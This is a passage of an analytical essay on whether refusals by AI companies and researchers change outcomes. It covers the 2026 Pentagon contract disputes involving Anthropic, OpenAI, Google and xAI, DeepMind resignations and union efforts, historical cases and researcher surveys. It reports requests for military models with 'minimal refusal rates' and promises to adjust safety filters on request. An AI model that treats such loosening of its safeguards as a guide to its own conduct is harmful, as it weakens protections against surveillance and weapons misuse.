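xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems before Anthropic's deadline arrived. OpenAI followed on 27 February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement with the Pentagon just hours after he had publicly backed Anthropic's stand, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI said it had obtained the protections that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic, and others. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reports that OpenAI claimed its deal had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI work. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud with its own safety systems and involve its cleared staff. It also published a few sentences of the contract.

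Critics noticed that these sentences mostly restated existing law. Customers cancelled subscriptions, some OpenAI staff objected, and within days Altman went back to Michael to ask for changes. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on stronger language on surveillance but had not yet formally signed it.

| Subject | Wording OpenAI first published | Wording after the revision |
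|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies |
| Intelligence agencies | No separate limit | Agencies such as the NSA need a further change to the contract |
| Weapons | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | The same |

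The surveillance clause improved a good deal. The first version forbade only unconstrained monitoring, and almost any programme has some constraints. The second explicitly mentions the purchase of commercial data, the gap that had worried Amodei. The word "intentional" is still a weakness, because an agency can collect a great deal of information about Americans while targeting foreigners.

The weapons clause did not change, and it forbids only what the Pentagon's own policy already forbids. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules in force when it signed, so a looser policy later would not loosen the contract. That protection would be useful, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI has never published the whole agreement. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that the company was asking the public to trust Altman, Trump and Hegseth on the basis of a few snippets.

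In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was probably too dismissive, because Anthropic's limits had depended entirely on the military keeping its word, whereas a company that runs the model itself can at least block some requests. Whether OpenAI's arrangement is better than Anthropic's depends on how often the Pentagon lets the safeguards block anything.

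Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in early March. She objected that the company had not thought hard enough about surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation. The revision was already under way, so her resignation did not cause it.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

Six months later, Sam Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) described a contract document from the records of a lawsuit. It required OpenAI to provide the military with a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates". The document expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract. Both sides signed a separate form showing that OpenAI accepted the expansion on 6 February 2026, three weeks before Anthropic's deadline.

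OpenAI denies agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesman said the document looked like an early draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon had removed it before anyone signed.

There are reasons to doubt this. The Intercept asked the government for final contracts only, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer at first confirmed that the document was the signed version in force. Hours later, after the reporters contacted OpenAI, the government withdrew that confirmation and said it needed more time to look into it. A Pentagon spokesman then said that the phrase did not appear in any "current" contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether it appeared in an earlier one.

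But government lawyers do make mistakes about which version of a document is final, and OpenAI issued a specific denial that a signed copy would easily disprove. The records show what the Pentagon wanted but don't establish what OpenAI agreed to, and nobody has shown that OpenAI built such a model.

A request for fewer refusals can have a legitimate purpose. Commercial models often decline to discuss explosives or poisons, and a bomb disposal team needs answers about both. But the same change could remove the safeguards OpenAI had offered in response to Anthropic's concerns. Without the full contract, outsiders can't tell which refusals the military wanted to remove.

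### Google's staff and the classified agreement

In April more than 600 Google employees, many of them at its AI laboratory DeepMind, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. They argued that Google could not know how its models were being used on classified networks, so it could avoid contributing to serious harm only by staying off them. The number of signatures later rose to about 1,000.

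Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon anyway, almost immediately. It allows the military to use Google's models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. According to The Information, which first reported the terms, both sides state that the models are not intended and should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the agreement gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Google also promised to help adjust its safety settings and filters if the government asked.

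The two limits are therefore statements of intent. If the Pentagon decided a surveillance programme was lawful, Google could object, but the contract would not let it stop the programme. Anthropic lost its contracts because it had insisted on a prohibition.

Google's defence is that it is one of many suppliers. A spokeswoman said in April that the company was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of AI laboratories and cloud companies supporting national security. She said it still believed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED. Being one of many suppliers reduces Google's responsibility for the military having AI at all. But it is about as good an argument for refusing, because Google could have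 done so without leaving the military short of AI.

The staff campaign was weaker than the one over Maven. More than 4,000 people signed in 2018, roughly 4 percent of the workforce at Google's parent company. In 2026 about half a percent signed, out of a workforce that had grown from fewer than 100,000 to about 190,000. Google had also dropped its pledge against weapons in 2025, so the signatories could no longer cite it to their managers.

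Google employees who objected in 2026 also had a harder task than those who had protested Maven. Maven was a separate project that engineers could decline to work on, but in 2026 the Pentagon was buying access to Gemini, a general model that Google would have built for its other customers anyway. An engineer who improves Gemini's reasoning improves the military's version too, even if she doesn't know about the contract. To avoid contributing to the military's version, she would have to stop working on Gemini altogether.

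### Alex Turner and Sofia Liguori

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, spent months trying to change the agreement before he left. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), which he published on 15 July, describes how he lobbied senior colleagues and outside scientists and wrote a framework of limits and oversight for government AI contracts. He wrote the framework in his own time, and specialists in military and surveillance law reviewed it. He took his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and when that failed he messaged the chief executive.

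Turner writes that senior managers insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon, that nobody evaluated his framework, and that Google then quietly signed. This is one side's account, from someone who lost the argument, but the limits in the signed agreement are weaker than he had asked for, which gives his account some support.

He is particularly hard on colleagues who had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons and stayed. In an appendix, he answers the objection that some of them may have been saving their influence for a more important decision. Dean did speak up outside the company by signing a legal brief in support of Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief for Anthropic in the Washington case, in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their own employers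 were then signing, or had just signed, the kind of contract Anthropic had refused.

Sofia Liguori, an engineer, joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power more efficiently through electrical grids. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she began to doubt her place at the company when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. She stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October and urged her colleagues in a letter to "stay human".

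Neither resignation changed the contract, but Liguori's had a smaller effect within the company. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), she published DeepMind's employment agreement, which bars researchers from disparaging the company for the rest of their lives, and DeepMind is now considering amending that clause for existing staff. If it does, the next person to leave will be able to explain why, which would help anyone relying on public resignations to find out what a secret contract involves.

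### The DeepMind union

Some of Liguori's former colleagues instead want a union that could negotiate a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, including work on technology that would help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or carry out surveillance. Their campaign began in February 2025, when Google removed its weapons pledge. They also intend to ask Google to withdraw from its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries.

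Talks with the company about recognising a union voluntarily went badly. On 12 November two British unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to order a ballot. By 1 December the vote had not taken place, and no date was public. The union would cover about 1,000 staff according to Bot Mutiny, or 1,200 according to Steinhorn.

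DeepMind says it has listened to staff on both sides and acted in good faith. It argues that a union may negotiate over hours and holidays but not over which contracts the company takes. Legally, it is probably right, because British employers have to bargain with a recognised union only over pay, hours and holidays unless they agree to more. The staff could therefore win the ballot and still have no legal way to get a right to refuse.

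They would have to rely on being hard to replace, as AI researchers usually have. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind worries a lot about people leaving and has made no layoffs in years. Liguori pointed out that systems like Gemini need constant maintenance and that no laboratory could risk a strike, though she did not think one was close.

A right to refuse projects would also achieve less now than it would have at Google in 2018. It would protect an engineer who refused to adjust Gemini's filters for the Pentagon or to build a targeting tool on top of Gemini, but it wouldn't affect the military's use of the ordinary model, because that use involves no separate project to refuse.

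### What changed in access, contracts and models

Anthropic's refusal hardly reduced the military's access to AI. OpenAI signed on the day of the deadline, xAI had already agreed, and Google joined two months later. Trump and Hegseth had allowed up to six months for phasing out Claude, and in early March the Pentagon's technology chief set a limit of 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That gave the military until about the start of September to install replacements. For general use, there was probably almost no gap in access. Tools that contractors had built around Claude may have taken longer to convert, and in April the Pentagon was still considering what to use in Maven.

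Even Claude's removal was incomplete. By April the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model, while the department was arguing in court that Anthropic was too dangerous to use.

The refusal kept Claude out of two kinds of military work only if the Pentagon had meant to use it for them, and there is no public evidence that it had. Another company's model is now available on looser terms. The staff protests at Google did not keep any technology from the military.

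Contract terms changed more, mostly in the Pentagon's favour. In 2025 the military used Claude under two firm prohibitions. By spring 2026 three of Anthropic's competitors had accepted "any lawful use" terms, with qualifications of varying strength.

OpenAI's revised surveillance clause is the main exception, and Anthropic probably deserves some credit for it. Anthropic's public refusal had made the two limits widely known, so customers and journalists could compare OpenAI's wording with them. OpenAI's staff also objected, but their influence is hard to separate from that of the customers who were leaving. Google's staff protested too, but Google had no comparable loss of customers and kept the terms it had negotiated.

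Changes to the models themselves are the hardest to see. Anthropic already supplied the government with a version of Claude that refused fewer requests than the commercial one, so it had never objected to adapting a model for military use. Google's promise to adjust its filters and the Pentagon's request to OpenAI both suggest a move towards models that refuse less. None of the companies is known to have built a new safeguard into its military models because of a staff protest. A company could have done so without telling anyone, but OpenAI and Google would have had good reason to publicise it.

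## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the nine cases. Its last column rates the evidence that the refusal or restraint, rather than something else that happened around the same time, caused the outcome.

| Case | Who withheld what | Outcome | How long it lasted | Who stepped in | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Biologists: two kinds of experiment | Later, then on different terms | Seven-month pause; labs still match containment to risk | Nobody during the pause | Strong |
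| Flu viruses and mirror bacteria | Flu researchers: their own experiments. US government: funding. Biologists: work towards mirror bacteria | Flu: later, on different terms. Mirror bacteria: nobody has built them | Flu: about a year from 2012, up to 38 months from 2014. Mirror bacteria: since 2024 | Few or none | Strong for flu, weak for mirror bacteria |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI: the full model | Later, and someone else released it first | About six months | Two students at Brown University | Strong |
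| Models and methods since GPT-2 | OpenAI, Anthropic and others: weights, designs, some access | Later for the public | About two years for GPT-3, roughly two to seven months for recent models | Open developers and rival laboratories | Fair for the delay, mixed for the motive |
| KAIST boycott, 2018 | Professors elsewhere: collaboration | Nothing changes, apart from a promise | Boycott: five days. Promise: no end date | Nobody needed to | Strong for the promise, none for any weapon |
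| Project Maven, 2018 | Google, under staff pressure: further work | Someone else builds it | Delay of zero to nine months | Xnor.ai, Palantir, Microsoft, Amazon | Strong for Google's exit, weak for any delay |
| Police face recognition, 2020 | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft: sales to US police | Someone else supplies it | Since June 2020 | Clearview AI, NEC and others | Strong for the timing, weak for any effect on police |
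| Cloud services for Israel | Microsoft: some services to one intelligence unit | Someone else supplies it; nothing changes at Google | Since September 2025 | Reportedly Amazon | Fair: press evidence mattered more than protest |
| Military terms, 2026 | Anthropic: two uses of Claude | Someone else supplies it, on looser terms | Since February 2026 | OpenAI, xAI, Google | Strong |

People who withheld something that nobody else had usually delayed it. When a company refused a customer, the customer usually went to another supplier. Mirror bacteria are the only case where the thing was never built, and nobody could have built them by now even without restraint.

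The comparison probably understates what refusal can do, because all nine cases are well known. A refusal tends to become famous when it starts a public fight over a project that somebody badly wants. When a manager quietly drops an idea because her engineers would hate it, the decision goes unreported.

### What might explain the pattern

Six factors could explain why some efforts achieved more than others. Nine cases are too few to separate their effects, especially since the biologists of 1974 had several factors in their favour at once. Each factor also explains at least one case badly.

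The number of capable substitutes explains more of the table than anything else. Suppose that each group able to do the work has an 80 percent chance of refusing, and that they all decide independently:

chance that everyone refuses = 0.8ⁿ, where n is the number of capable groups

The chance that every group holds back is 51 percent with three groups, 11 percent with ten and about 0.1 percent with thirty. The biologists did better than these odds because they decided together. GPT-2 fits this calculation least well. More than five groups had rebuilt it by late August 2019, but the public still waited six months for a full-sized copy because most groups that could release one didn't.

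The cost of replication helps explain why the public waited six months for a copy of GPT-2 and two years for one of GPT-3. It is least useful for explaining the case of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public in 2026. Mythos almost certainly cost far more to build than GPT-3, yet OpenAI was selling a model with apparently similar hacking skills about two weeks later. High costs deter newcomers much more than they deter a rival that has already paid them.

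Institutions can accept a narrow demand more easily than a broad one. The Berg letter asked for a halt to only two kinds of experiment, and biologists complied. The professors who boycotted KAIST also made a narrow demand, but KAIST met it within hours because it could do so without dropping any projects.

A shared funder can keep researchers from breaking a pause, as the National Institutes of Health did for recombinant DNA. In the 2026 dispute, however, the Pentagon was a customer of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and it used that position to get restrictions removed.

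Something that doesn't exist yet should also be easier to stop, which is the main argument for acting early on mirror bacteria. Recombinant DNA is the exception, because the method had worked for about a year when the biologists paused, and other scientists were already asking for the materials. But nobody had a product to lose, which may have mattered more.

Finally, suppliers should be less likely to refuse a customer that can punish them. Project Maven fits this prediction worst. Google left the project while it was still pursuing the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract, and the Pentagon later gave it a share of the contract that replaced JEDI. In 2026 the Pentagon did punish a supplier, Anthropic, which kept refusing. The punishment may have had more effect on other companies. Nolan notes that Google could now cite the legal and business risks of refusing.

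### Forty-three disputes over AI

Pi and colleagues looked for patterns in a wider set of disputes. They found 87 candidates in earlier studies, the news and a public database of AI incidents, and kept 43 in which someone made a specific demand of an identifiable institution. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. They disagreed on 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed some evidence, and settled these together.

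Most of the disputes did not involve researchers refusing work. One concerned an algorithm that had cut disabled people's care hours in Arkansas, and another concerned an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a passenger about fares. Only the disputes over Maven and Project Nimbus, the Israeli cloud contract, involved technology staff objecting to their own employers' contracts.

The study sorts outcomes into four types, and one dispute can produce several:

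- **Individual:** someone gets compensation or a corrected decision.
- **System-level:** the institution repairs the system or abandons it.
- **Structural:** a law, a policy or the way an institution works changes.
- **Minimal or unresolved:** little or nothing changes.

By the study's coding, institutions abandoned the system in 16 of the 43 disputes, and six had produced only a symbolic result or none.

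Institutions gave way more readily when they had another way to do the job. In 2020 the British government dropped an algorithm for grading school-leavers within days, because it could use teachers' assessments instead. Another supplier of the same algorithm has the opposite effect, because it helps the customer keep the algorithm. This is why Google's refusal to work on Maven was ineffective.

The distinction also matters for interpreting the count of 16. Pi and colleagues include Maven among the abandoned systems and treat the dispute as settled within a year. That is correct for Google, but the Pentagon never abandoned the system.

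Alternatives were one of five factors in the study. The others were clear evidence of harm, a visible coalition, someone able to enforce a change, and how campaigners framed the problem. Pi and colleagues argue that one strong factor cannot make up for the lack of another, so a large coalition may achieve nothing if nobody can enforce its demands. Their argument is plausible, but they chose cases for variety and good documentation, so the study can't show how much each factor matters.

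### The letter asking for a six-month pause

In one of the 43 disputes, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, but unlike the biologists, the developers did not pause. Pi and colleagues class the result as symbolic, though they credit the letter with prompting discussion of regulation and safety audits.

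Most signatories of the 2023 pause letter did not stop any work of their own. Few were training models on the scale the letter covered, and Musk, who signed it, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The Berg letter's signatories included the two scientists who had developed the technique, and at least some signatories could have done the experiments they were asking others to defer. Some of the people most likely to break the moratorium had therefore agreed to it.

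Pi and colleagues suggest that campaigns like this one stall because the harm has not happened yet and the demand threatens an institution's core interests. The first reason is weak, since the biologists of 1974 couldn't point to any actual harm either. The second is much better, because AI companies, unlike the biologists, had products and investors to protect.

Personal sacrifice doesn't make up for a lack of leverage. In 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on a 30-day hunger strike to press Anthropic to pause its development of advanced AI. He risked far more than anyone who had signed a letter, but he had no work to withhold, and there were no reports that the company spoke to him.

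### How much bargaining power do AI staff have?

AI companies' employees do have work to withhold. In 2020 Belfield tried to explain when this gives them influence, using a definition from labour economics in which one side has bargaining power if failing to reach a deal would hurt the other side badly, while it could avoid or bear the harm to itself. An engineer who can leave for an equally good job loses little if a protest fails, while her employer may need months to replace her.

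Belfield considered five influences on that balance and made cautious forecasts about each.

| Influence | Belfield's view in 2020 | The position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Favours staff: it needs constant upkeep, and companies depend on public opinion | OpenAI lost customers over its Pentagon deal and revised it; Google kept its terms |
| The structure of bargaining | Favours employers: few unions, many non-disclosure agreements | Still few unions, but a campaign at DeepMind; several companies have dismissed protesters |
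| How companies do the work | Favours staff: a skeleton crew cannot keep things going | AI writes much of the code |
| Supply of specialists | Favours staff, though many more graduates are coming | Layoffs across the industry, but none at DeepMind for years |
| Commitment to acting together | Fairly strong, but may weaken as the field grows | About half a percent of Google's workforce signed the 2026 letter, against 4 percent in 2018 |

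The public has kept much of its influence over companies. Belfield had predicted that companies selling to the public would be more sensitive to public opinion than a firm like Palantir. After customers left OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic". Google also sells to the public but did not give way, so this sensitivity matters only when customers leave.

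Staff bargaining power has probably become concentrated in a smaller group since 2018. Laura Nolan, the former Google engineer who blamed layoffs for weakening staff, also told Fortune that companies think AI may even replace engineers. Yet DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that their skills were hard to replace, and that the field moves so fast that a new recruit's training might be out of date before it finished. Both accounts are probably right, because a company can replace someone who maintains an ordinary product more easily than one of the few people who know how to train its best model. Even the DeepMind organisers want a union soon, before managers can claim that AI could replace researchers as well.

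Belfield discussed non-disclosure agreements but not dismissal, the largest gap in his account. Google and Microsoft have dismissed protesters since he wrote, and each dismissal gives the next protester more reason to expect to lose their job.

In an appendix, Belfield wrote that American AI companies would work widely on autonomous weapons only if their staff, their managers and the government all agreed. This was a fair description of Maven, where engineers had to build something for the military, but it no longer applied in 2026, when managers could sell the Pentagon a general model that their staff had already built for everyone.

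Unions could restore some of that influence, and Belfield expected that new labour laws might help them. Britain has since passed a law that gives unions a right to enter workplaces. Stan (2026) reported in November, in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, that Google will let the union Prospect recruit at its UK offices as a result. The right to recruit still falls far short of the power to veto a contract. Steinhorn quotes figures showing that 3.7 percent of workers in computing and mathematical jobs in the United States belong to a union, compared with about 10 percent elsewhere.

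Some organisers have lost patience with the usual methods. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), an interview study, quotes one who favoured "militant unionism" because it might win more, though it was riskier. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) argues that AI staff can still shape what companies build, but accepts that their resistance seems to have declined. Belfield had warned that their influence might shrink but doubted that it would disappear, and so far he has been right.

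### How many researchers would refuse military work?

Researchers' bargaining power matters only if they are willing to use it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey, conducted in September and October 2019, of 524 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. About 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 percent for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 percent for military logistics. If their own organisation decided to work on autonomous weapons, 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly.

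A survey of people in industry found much less opposition to military work in general. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports the survey, which polled 160 AI professionals at US companies between March and May 2020. About 38 percent were positive about Pentagon-funded projects, nearly 40 percent neutral and fewer than a quarter negative.

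Willingness to work on a project depended heavily on its type. Of those who read about a system to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86 percent were willing to work on it. Only 42 percent were willing to work on augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers, which closely resemble the ones Microsoft's staff had protested against a year earlier. Few considered resigning over any of the projects. These figures are rough, because only 19 people answered the question about American headsets and only 4 percent of those contacted took part in the survey.

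RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. At least a third of those at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, according to Executive Gov. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares this survey with the one by Aiken and colleagues and concludes that most technology professionals were willing to work on Pentagon projects.

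Perhaps a third of researchers said they might leave over autonomous weapons, and far fewer objected to military work as such. Resignations are much rarer. About a dozen people left Google over Maven, or one for every 330 who signed the petition. The comparison is unfair to the survey respondents because Maven was not an autonomous weapon, but people often find it easier to say in a survey that they would quit than to do it. Even if 31 percent did resign, the remaining researchers could probably finish the work.

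All three surveys also predate Russia's full invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT, both of which may have changed people's minds.

Researchers seemed more willing to accept restraint in publishing. In the 2019 survey, 59 percent agreed that institutions should discuss the ethics of publishing work before releasing it. While 84 percent thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22 percent said the same of the trained model. OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2 when they answered, and their views fit that approach. The survey gives much less support to the later practice of keeping the method secret as well.

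### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

A colleague might tell a researcher who is considering refusing a project that someone else will do the work about as well and about as soon. If so, refusing would change only who gets paid, and the researcher would lose any chance to make the project safer from within.

Google's defence of its Pentagon agreement is close to this argument. Besides OpenAI and xAI, Google could point to Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all accepted similar terms by May 2026, according to Nolan. The argument also fits the cases of Maven, police face recognition and the Israeli intelligence unit, because each customer found another supplier.

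But while each of those companies could cite the others as alternative suppliers, the Pentagon would have struggled to find a comparable American model if they had all refused. A company's decision can also influence later ones. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that contracts like Google's could make such terms normal and much harder to tighten later, when the models are more capable.

One reply to the argument is that delay has value even if someone else eventually does the work. Its value depends on what people do with the time. During the first two months of restricted access to Mythos, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. The 2012 flu pause gave the US government time to start writing rules. Joseph Redmon may have delayed the next version of his object detector by a few months, but nobody is known to have used that time to make object detection safer.

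Another reply is that the substitute may be slower or less skilled. Pentagon officials feared this when Google left Maven, but Palantir had a working pilot within six months. A substitute may also be less careful, which is a reason to stay. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Nolan that Google's terms looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said Google's terms oblige it to remove safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. Anthropic's refusal therefore left the military using other models under looser limits, but Anthropic could have stayed only by dropping its own two limits.

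Some people refuse without expecting to change anything. Sofia Liguori told Steinhorn that she could no longer find the motivation to work at DeepMind. If someone leaves because she is ashamed of her employer, the company's ability to replace her doesn't give her a reason to stay.

The most ambitious reply is that refusal can lead to rules that also bind the people who would otherwise take over the work. The biologists are the best example. The NIH made their recommendations conditions of funding, though these did not bind private companies. The 2024 warning about mirror bacteria probably influenced American funding rules as well. But campaigners against autonomous weapons have sought a treaty for more than a decade without getting one, and Congress never passed the face recognition law that Amazon and Microsoft said they were waiting for.

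San Francisco's ban on police use came before the companies' refusals and followed a campaign by 26 local organisations, so the refusals cannot have caused it. In March 2024 the city's voters weakened the ban by passing a measure that lets the police adopt new surveillance tools first and seek approval within a year.
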